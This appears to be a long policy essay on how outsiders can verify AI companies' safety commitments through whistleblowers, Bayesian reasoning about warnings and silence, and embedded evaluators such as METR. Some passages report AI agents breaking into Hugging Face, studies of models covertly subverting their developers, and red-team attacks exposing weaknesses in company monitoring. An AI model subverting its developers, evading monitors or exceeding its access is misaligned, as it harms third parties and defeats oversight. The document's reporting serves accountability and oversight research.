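Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare ten methods of detecting unauthorized training or data centers. While chips that automatically report forbidden uses would need much more development, they class whistleblowing among the methods that need little further research and no permission from the suspected country. But whistleblowers may lack access to the important facts or give incomplete, biased or false information, and a country could evade them through secrecy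 and small teams. Wasil and colleagues recommend using whistleblowers' reports to trigger inspections, which could look for the specific evidence described. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. A method in which an AI system would examine secret data and report only the conclusion gets a medium rating and a timeline of one to four years.

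The most detailed comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and spying. The paper calls whistleblower programs simple and ready to use but of "unclear effectiveness", because they depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews have the same problem if staff can lie convincingly. Features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they still pose unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

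*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It includes whistleblowing among its verification methods, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter. Pessimism is particularly important when assessing whistleblowing, because a government determined to cheat can watch its scientists' homes and phones, which an AI company cannot legally do.

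Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about large projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 of its own contributors, and Google's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254. A violation that needed hundreds of such people would be hard to keep secret. But these lists show how many people helped build a model, and far fewer would know whether the company had kept a particular promise about it. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation could reduce the number of people involved.

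Two of their ideas would work just as well for a company's promises. One is to have many employees visit the verifier's office regularly, for the same length of time, so that the company can't tell which of them reported something. The other is to show employees their company's claims about work they know and ask whether they are correct. An employee who is unaware of any violation may still notice a wrong date, so this could catch a breach that nobody inside has recognized. For example, the person who granted access to a model and the person who tested it might each know only part of what happened.

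Technical methods could check some commitments better than any witness. For example, a reliable record of what ran on a company's chips could show whether and when it tested the final version of a model. But an outsider would need a document or a witness to learn that the company's leaders had privately concluded that the model was dangerous.

### How AI companies differ

Most people who expose corporate fraud have better records to work from than anyone who wants to check an AI company. Analysts, auditors and short sellers start from accounts that public companies must publish in a standard form, and a false number in one place tends to contradict figures elsewhere. Safety tests have no such bookkeeping system. Employees might therefore account for a larger share of exposures in AI than the 12% in the fraud study. But with fewer outsiders able to help, the share of violations exposed could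 be even lower than a third.

In some ways, AI employees are better placed to expose violations. Many of them joined their companies because they were worried about the dangers, which was hardly true of Volkswagen's engine designers, and reporters follow their companies closely. Kahn's sources went to the press about OpenAI's missing computing power ten months after the company promised it, far sooner than anyone spoke up in the Soviet Union or at Volkswagen. But an AI employee may not be sure that the company has broken its word, whereas the Volkswagen engineers knew they were breaking the law.

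Speed matters more in AI than in any of these fields. The typical fraud in ACFE's report lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, but a company that finds an embezzler after a year can still stop the losses and perhaps recover some of the money. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models lasted two weeks. If a company broke a promise about either period and an insider took 12 months to report it, the company would probably have already replaced the model.

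## What can outsiders infer from a warning, and from silence?

Most of the time, outsiders hear nothing. A company releases a model, a year passes, and no employee has said that the company skipped a promised test. This silence is reassuring if somebody would probably have spoken up, but almost worthless if everyone who knew would have kept quiet. To judge a warning, outsiders also have to consider how often employees report a broken promise when the company has kept it.

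### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a safety commitment, it needs three numbers:

- v is the chance that the company broke the commitment, as an outsider would estimate it before hearing from any insider.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that insiders expose a breach.
- f is the chance of a false alarm, in which an insider reports a breach although the company kept its word.

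After a warning, the chance that the company broke the commitment is vq / (vq + (1 − v)f). After silence, it is v(1 − q) / (v(1 − q) + (1 − v)(1 − f)). In each formula, the numerator is the probability that the company broke the commitment and the outsider observed that outcome, and the denominator is the total probability of that outcome, whether or not the company broke the commitment.

Suppose that companies break 30% of their commitments (v = 0.3) and that insiders raise false alarms about 5% of the ones they keep (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 commitments, companies then break 300 and keep 700:

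| Detection probability | What outsiders hear | Broken commitments | Kept commitments | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6 | A warning | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| q = 0.6 | Silence | 120 | 665 | 15% |
| q = 0.1 | A warning | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| q = 0.1 | Silence | 270 | 665 | 29% |

If q is 0.6, outsiders who hear no warning should halve their estimate of the chance of a breach. If q is 0.1, they should lower it by only about one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but a low q is realistic, since all sources of exposure together catch only about a third of corporate frauds.

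A warning can be strong evidence even when q is low, because its strength depends on the ratio of q to f. With q at 0.1 and f at 0.05, a warning is only twice as likely after a breach as after a kept promise. If the false-alarm rate, f, fell to 0.01, a warning would be ten times as likely after a breach and would raise the chance of one from 30% to 81%. Employees are less likely to be wrong about whether a particular test ran by a particular date than about whether the company is being reckless, so specific reports are more credible. Silence, however, is weak evidence of a kept promise when q is low. With q at 0.1, it would lower the chance of a breach only from 30% to 28%, even if employees never raised a false alarm.

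The inference also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks a company breaks only 5% of its commitments should put the chance of a breach at 39% after a warning, even with q at 0.6 and f at 0.05. That person can reasonably ask for a second source, even if the same warning would convince a more suspicious observer.

Outsiders can also easily overestimate q if they infer it from lively public debate among the staff of a company that keeps its promises. But q describes what happens when a company breaks a promise, and a company that intends to break one has good reason to make q small first, for example by reducing the number of people who would notice.

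### The number of witnesses

If n witnesses know of a breach and each independently has a chance p of revealing it within a year, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten witnesses and p = 0.05, q is about 40%.

At the same 5%, about 18 witnesses give a q of 0.6, while two give a q of 0.1. So if a company reduces the number of witnesses from 18 to two, its employees' silence goes from useful evidence to almost none. The five to ten people who might know about every test of a new model would give a q between 0.23 and 0.40.

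More time, like more witnesses, raises the chance that someone speaks. If ten witnesses each have a 5% chance of speaking in a year, the chance that at least one speaks is about 4% in the first month and 79% over three years. Silence soon after a release should therefore count for very little.

The formula overstates q if witnesses tend to speak or stay silent together. They may share a manager, a lawyer's advice or a belief that the rule doesn't apply. If each witness had a 10% chance of speaking in half of all companies and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 5%, but ten witnesses would give a q of 33% instead of 40%. If all ten always did the same thing, q would be 5%.

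Anything that makes employees more willing to speak will probably raise both q and f. Suppose a company has ten witnesses to any breach, each with a 5% chance of revealing it, and 1,000 employees who each have a 0.005% chance of raising a false alarm about a kept promise. Then q is 40% and f is about 5%. If better protection makes everyone four times as likely to speak, q rises to 89% and f to 18%. With v still at 0.3, a warning now raises the chance of a breach to 68% instead of 78%, but silence lowers it to 5% instead of 21%. This is a good and underrated argument for a right to warn. The main benefit in this example is that outsiders can start to trust silence, which also helps companies that keep their promises.

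### When each witness waits for another

We have so far assumed that each witness ignores the others. In practice, an employee who knows that nine colleagues saw the same thing may hope that one of them will speak. Diekmann (1985) analyzed this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone in a group gains a benefit, b, if at least one person acts, and each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would prefer that someone else act, but if nobody does, nobody gets the benefit.

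The solution assumes that everybody has the same chance, s, of holding back, and that nobody can do better by changing their mind. A person who acts loses c for certain, while a person who waits loses b only if none of the other n − 1 people acts, which happens with probability s^(n−1). The expected losses are equal when s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the formula in Diekmann (1993). The chance that all n people hold back is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

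A lone witness would always speak, because the benefit exceeds the cost. With more witnesses, the result is very different from that of the independent formula:

| Witnesses | Chance that nobody speaks if they act independently (p = 0.05) | Chance that nobody speaks in the volunteer's dilemma (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that any one witness speaks in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 50% |
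| 3 | 86% | 35% | 29% |
| 10 | 60% | 46% | 7% |
| 100 | Under 1% | Nearly 50% | Under 1% |

The two middle columns use different invented numbers, so only the direction of change in each is worth comparing. Extra witnesses make silence less likely if they act independently and more likely if they wait for one another. In the dilemma, the cost of speaking matters more than the number of witnesses. If c/b is 0.9, for example, the chance that nobody speaks is 81% with two witnesses and approaches 90% as more are added.

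Diekmann's prediction about large groups is probably too pessimistic. Experiments have generally not confirmed it, and *Let George Do It* notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome this kind of problem. The game also assumes that each person who speaks faces the same penalty however many others speak. A company can more easily punish one critic than 13, so employees who speak together may each be punished less severely, as the signatories of the Right to Warn letter presumably hoped. If the penalty for each person falls fast enough as more people speak, a larger group can become more likely to speak.

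The game also has solutions in which one particular person always acts and everyone else relies on them. Diekmann points out that groups usually can't reach these without coordinating. A team could coordinate by agreeing in advance who will report a broken commitment, but need-to-know rules may prevent its members from discussing it.

However, compartmentalization can also work against the company, because a witness who believes she is the only one can't leave the warning to a colleague. Cutting the number of witnesses from ten to one removes nine people who might have talked, but the remaining one may feel much more responsible for speaking up.

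### Grimes's estimate of how often people leak

Nobody has measured p at AI companies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it from three American secrets that insiders eventually exposed, so that he could test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, his model treats 1 − (1 − p)^N as the average number of leaks per year. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

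For each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and then solved for p:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
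| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate to give the conspiracy its best chance of staying secret. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within four years.

Grimes's model implies that small groups can usually keep a secret, although news reports presented it as mathematical evidence that conspiracies unravel. Ten witnesses would have about a 0.004% chance per year of exposing a breach at the lowest rate, and 0.25% at the highest. By Grimes's figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. The model therefore doesn't support the argument that a company must be keeping its promises because "someone would have talked."

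Its rates are very rough. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, when nobody knows how many never did. Leaving those out makes p too high, but Grimes also counted the staff of whole institutions instead of only the people who knew, which makes p too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the figure for PRISM includes the agency's whole staff, even janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people were involved. None of the three cases concerns a small group, the kind most likely to witness a broken safety commitment. Grimes acknowledged that both the headcounts and the choice of cases were uncertain, but thought the true rate for most conspiracies was probably higher than his estimate. His later *Correction* changed the equations for groups whose size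 varies over time, but not his conclusions.

The estimate of p depends heavily on how many people knew the secret. Grimes says 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the center of the forensic scandal. If nobody else knew, the same calculation would give a p of about 0.4% per year, 18 times his highest figure. The case of OpenAI's missing computing power suggests a much higher rate. About half a dozen people told Kahn about it within ten months, and the team had about 25 members at the end. If most of his sources came from that team, p was roughly 20%. But this secret also came out, so the estimate probably exaggerates how often employees talk. With ten witnesses, q would be about 4% at the first rate and 89% at the second. That range is too wide for outsiders to tell how much evidence an AI company's silence provides.

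Who the witnesses are may matter as much as how many there are. Hagen reports a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three people who exposed the secrets Grimes studied had taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, discovered the FBI's bad forensic work and wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about it between 1992 and 1997. If people who discover a breach are more likely to report it than those who committed it, p is lowest for decisions that only senior leaders know about, such as carrying on after a model has crossed a danger threshold.

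Grimes also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen disputes this, because people often don't believe leaks or can't tell what they prove. The OpenAI staffer who told Time about "related incidents" leaked something, but outsiders still don't know what the incidents were.

### When a company can punish whoever reports

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a case in which the accused can retaliate. For example, a regulator might rely on an employee's reports to decide when to act against a company, and the company can threaten to punish the employee if the regulator acts.

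Suppose a regulator inspects a company whenever it receives a report and never otherwise. An inspection then reveals that somebody reported, even if the regulator keeps the report secret. If only one employee knew about the breach, the company knows whom to punish. The employee can foresee this and stays silent, so the threat of punishment works without the company having to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a regulator who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

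One solution is for the regulator to inspect some companies at random, without waiting for a report. Suppose it inspects a quarter of them. If a company punishes its witness after every inspection, reporting raises her risk of punishment from 25% to 100%, instead of from zero to 100%. The company would also have to punish employees who had said nothing, which is expensive and might provoke them to talk.

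A company with few reports may still have many breaches. Suppose one company breaks 2% of its commitments and its employees report half of those breaches. Another breaks 20%, but its employees are afraid and report only one breach in 20. Both produce one report for every 100 commitments, so an outsider who only counts reports would think the two companies equally honest.

Outsiders could check whether fear keeps employees silent by comparing the number of reports before and after reporting becomes safer. If reports increase sharply while the company's conduct stays the same, fear caused some of the earlier silence. California's annual summaries of warnings, due from 2027, might eventually allow such comparisons, but there are no official figures from before the state's law took effect. A rise in reports could also be mistaken for a decline in safety when employees have only become less afraid.

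A company finds it harder to single out a reporter when dozens of employees know about a breach. But *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows that having several potential accusers doesn't always make reports informative. The paper models an offender who may wrong several people separately. If the penalty is very large compared with the gain from the offense, each victim becomes more willing to report when others do. The reports can then reveal almost nothing about whether an offense took place, and offenses become common. One remedy the paper proposes is a smaller penalty. The result may not carry over to AI companies, where several employees may witness the same breach, but lawmakers shouldn't assume that larger fines will always make reports more informative.

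Outsiders may also not know what is keeping employees quiet. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. When it released him in 2024, he at first thought he couldn't say so, because he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed. Secret contracts had lowered q, so the silence of former OpenAI employees before then was less reassuring than it appeared. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a more visible reason to give less weight to silence there since.

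### What makes a warning credible

A warning is strong evidence of a breach if the employee would have been much less likely to give it had the company kept its promise. This is one reason people pay attention to what an employee sacrifices to give a warning. Someone who gives up money or a career to speak is probably sincere. But sincere people can be mistaken, and a large sacrifice doesn't show that they were in a position to know whether the company broke its promise.

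Whether an employee could have seen the breach is therefore a separate question. An evaluator who says that a biology test never ran is a better source than a famous researcher who heard about it from a friend. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement that would have restricted his criticism of OpenAI, even though he believed refusing would cost him his shares. That makes it unlikely that he invented the story about the test in India, but he was repeating what others had told him.

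With q at 0.1 and f at 0.05, one warning raises the estimated chance of a breach from 30% to 46%, and a second, equally reliable and independent warning raises it to 63%. If both employees heard the story from the same colleague, the second warning adds almost nothing. Newspapers that rely on anonymous sources rarely reveal enough for readers to tell whether those sources are independent.

A company's reply to an allegation is informative if the company would have replied differently had the allegation been false. OpenAI's admission that it had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week was good evidence because the company had no reason to invent it. A bare denial is weak evidence, because a company that had broken its promise would probably deny it too.

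### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but none had reached as large an audience.

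Coxon's warning was costly. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Skeptics often dismiss such warnings as advertising for how powerful the technology is. Coxon could reply that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct" about what people at the company believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to Nolan, Samuel Marks,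 who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

These replies confirmed what employees believe and how far the research has got, but not that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's remark that it was trying its best suggests it wasn't. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also didn't name a safety commitment that either company had broken. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes what may come closest to a broken commitment, Anthropic's recent statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon's post suggests that he doubted this, but the statement is so vague that it's hard to imagine what would prove it false.

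Coxon's interview with Axios contains the most direct evidence about Anthropic's promises, and it slightly favors the company. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race might later lead a company to "skip steps in the oversight process". He had just accused his employer of gambling with people's lives, so he is unlikely to have defended its record to protect its reputation. But he was a pretraining researcher with four months at the company and may have seen little of how it tests its models or approves releases, so outsiders should be only slightly reassured.

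The resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment. A researcher with Coxon's beliefs might well have written the same post about a company that had kept every promise. If he was equally likely to write it either way, q equals f for this kind of warning, and the post doesn't change the chance of a breach, whatever he gave up. The two team leaders' statements are strong evidence that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, because they were unlikely to say so under their own names if they didn't believe it. If Anthropic later announces that it can safely build superintelligence, outsiders can point to Hubinger's admission and ask what has changed since September 2026.

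Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no evidence of specific misconduct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who had ignored a warning sign. But she also thought a resignation with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything. That could be true, but colleagues who follow Coxon's example may also leave out the details that outsiders need.

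A public hearing is one way to get those details, because questioners can ask a witness what he saw and when. At a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on October 5, insiders called for greater oversight, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The scheduled witnesses included Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Such an invitation makes speaking a little easier, so silence afterwards should count for slightly more. But if employees come forward confidentially, outsiders will see the same silence as if nobody had.

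### Achiam's objection

Coxon revealed no dangerous secrets. When Joshua Achiam objected to the Right to Warn letter in 2024, his main fear was that such secrets would be disclosed. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

His narrower rule would prevent dangerous leaks, but it would mainly protect general warnings, because proof of a broken promise is usually confidential, even when it is as harmless as the date of a test. When the proof is itself dangerous, an employee could describe it to a regulator in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

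Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, defended the letter as a way to get companies to set up confidential procedures that employees would use. A company has less reason to build a good internal channel if its employees have no alternative when that channel fails. This answers the charge that the signatories wanted staff to publish freely, but it doesn't remove the danger that an employee will wrongly decide the channel has failed and publish something harmful.

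Achiam's other worry was that product teams would shut safety staff out of sensitive meetings. The independent formula shows that this could cancel most of the benefit of a right to speak. Suppose the right doubles each witness's chance of revealing a breach from 5% to 10%. If the company responds by cutting the number of witnesses from ten to five, q rises only from 40% to 41%. If it cuts the number to eight, q rises to 57%.

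Amanda Askell's experience of launch discussions at Anthropic suggests that such exclusion is not inevitable. But she was describing objections she raised inside the company before a launch, while Achiam was worried about people who might criticize the launch publicly afterwards. A product manager could welcome internal objections and still fear public criticism. Askell thought colleagues included her because they trusted her to be reasonable, and they might also trust someone who would disclose a skipped test but never a technical secret.

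## Can evaluators placed inside the companies do the checking instead?

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Embedded evaluators can search for broken commitments without waiting for an employee to come forward, and they may see enough to confirm that a company kept a commitment. But the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, and the evaluators still need employees to tell them where to look.

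### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this description of their role, then attacks it. Amodei said that giving evaluators this access was the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and that Anthropic would do it whether or not its rivals did. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

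Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started placing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, Anthropic lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and internal tool access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

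*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, and its models' architecture (internal design). It encourages employees to share everything else with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It excludes architecture because evaluators also work with rivals and might accidentally leak something, and because architecture rarely matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception. The company also keeps the six evaluators apart from the rest of METR's staff. Leaks are a reasonable worry, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believed they had not accessed anything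 sensitive.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, and it makes the final decision on whether something belongs in one. METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified and how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For those in the lowest of its three tiers, the company decides what they see and must approve what they publish. Anthropic hopes to have several evaluators in the top tier eventually.

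In theory, these terms suit checking promises. The date of a test or the name of the committee that approved a release is hardly intellectual property, so METR could probably publish it. A team that can look across departments could also catch a breach that no single employee would see because each knows only part of it. And METR could check whether Anthropic had a pretraining run scheduled for November when Amodei announced that he was delaying it.

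### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risks in October and November, all under older or looser terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers wrote that they had not changed any conclusions during the publication process.

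The evaluators were still critical of Anthropic. They agreed that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Examples in the private version of the risk report, which showed worrying behavior and how the monitoring had responded, also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would expect. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the things it had removed from the public version.

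The finding most relevant to safety commitments came on November 5 and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's public risk report in August had put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

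The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

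At least 200 employees were allowed to read the unredacted report. Any of them could have noticed that the two versions gave different impressions, and perhaps some did, but the public learned of it from METR, up to three months later. METR also had data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with about fifteen staff interviews, so it could try to judge the whole company's progress, which no individual engineer can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

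Even with all this, METR was uncertain. It estimated that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An evaluator can give the public a second opinion on whether a company has crossed such a threshold, but the threshold is still hard to measure.

Readers also had to take much of that opinion on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". For this work Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it kept in its October terms. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged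 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster.

Redactions don't always matter so much. In its pilot study of four companies in February and March, METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it said otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, because competitors want to know how fast a company's research is moving and why. Redactions will therefore probably interfere less with checking a promised test than with checking a threshold for automated research.

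### OpenAI's four assessors and the White House Accord

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's proposal. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models; and the research lab Transluce. OpenAI says these organizations get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each project needs.

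Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of partners, but argues that they don't fulfill Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms support him. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

1. Training did not encourage it.
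2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but an employee who moves around the company would hear about other runs too. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

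These questions are valuable, and the third resembles one that members of Congress had asked OpenAI in August. But none of the projects he describes is a general check on whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. If the company skipped a promised biology test, an Apollo researcher studying subversion might never find out.

Mowshowitz also suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, because it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. A retreat is harder to establish. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Mowshowitz hopes they will lead to something closer to the original pledge.

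The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. Anthropic summarizes the relevant commitment as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord. If he is right, a company can satisfy it with a few short projects on subjects it helped to choose, so the public will learn little from the fact that a company has an auditor without also knowing what the auditor may access and publish.

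### What evaluators need from employees

Six people can't read everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents write, so they need somebody to tell them which records matter. Employees can point them to the right records by explaining what internal numbers mean, as researchers did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

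Other reviews worked similarly. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR obtained non-public evidence "in writing and verbally". 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks using the unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material, and answers to more than 70 questions over two months.

Evaluators depend on staff much less when they test a system themselves. In March, a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring reported several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported several in OpenAI's. They didn't need anyone's testimony to show that an attack worked. But an attack can't show who knew about a weakness and when, or whether a manager cancelled a test.

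A company could exploit this dependence to mislead its evaluators by choosing which employees they meet and coaching those employees beforehand. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Employee-like access makes gaming harder because evaluators can approach employees the company did not choose, but it works only if those employees are willing to talk.

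### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the incident. Their report revealed much about the scale of the attack and how the agents behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Without OpenAI's records, outsiders would have known mainly what Hugging Face, the victim, could see.

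The two groups called their investigation "brief", and it covered only part of the period in question. Their access was also limited, because the records they were studying belonged to the company under investigation. In late July, METR had published an outline of the questions that a thorough investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require. Its report on Hugging Face was much more limited than that.

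The investigation also relied on one employee, Tomek Korbak. He was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR, so many of METR's questions presumably went through him. OpenAI fired him around the start of October.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time. The three wrote to the company's safety committees and published the letter. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X, they gave these accounts:

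| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | He tried to follow company policy, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
| Balesni | Commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He consulted his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
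| Wang | Co-led the safety cases program | Reading an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new AI architectures that would be harder to monitor. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the firings.

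The public doesn't know which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, which policies they violated, or whether the company had warned the three beforehand. Either account could be partly true. A researcher may honestly believe a conversation was part of the job while the company honestly believes it revealed too much, particularly when the rules are new. A company would give OpenAI's explanation whether it was punishing a real leak or getting rid of people who talked too freely to evaluators, so the explanation is weak evidence for either.

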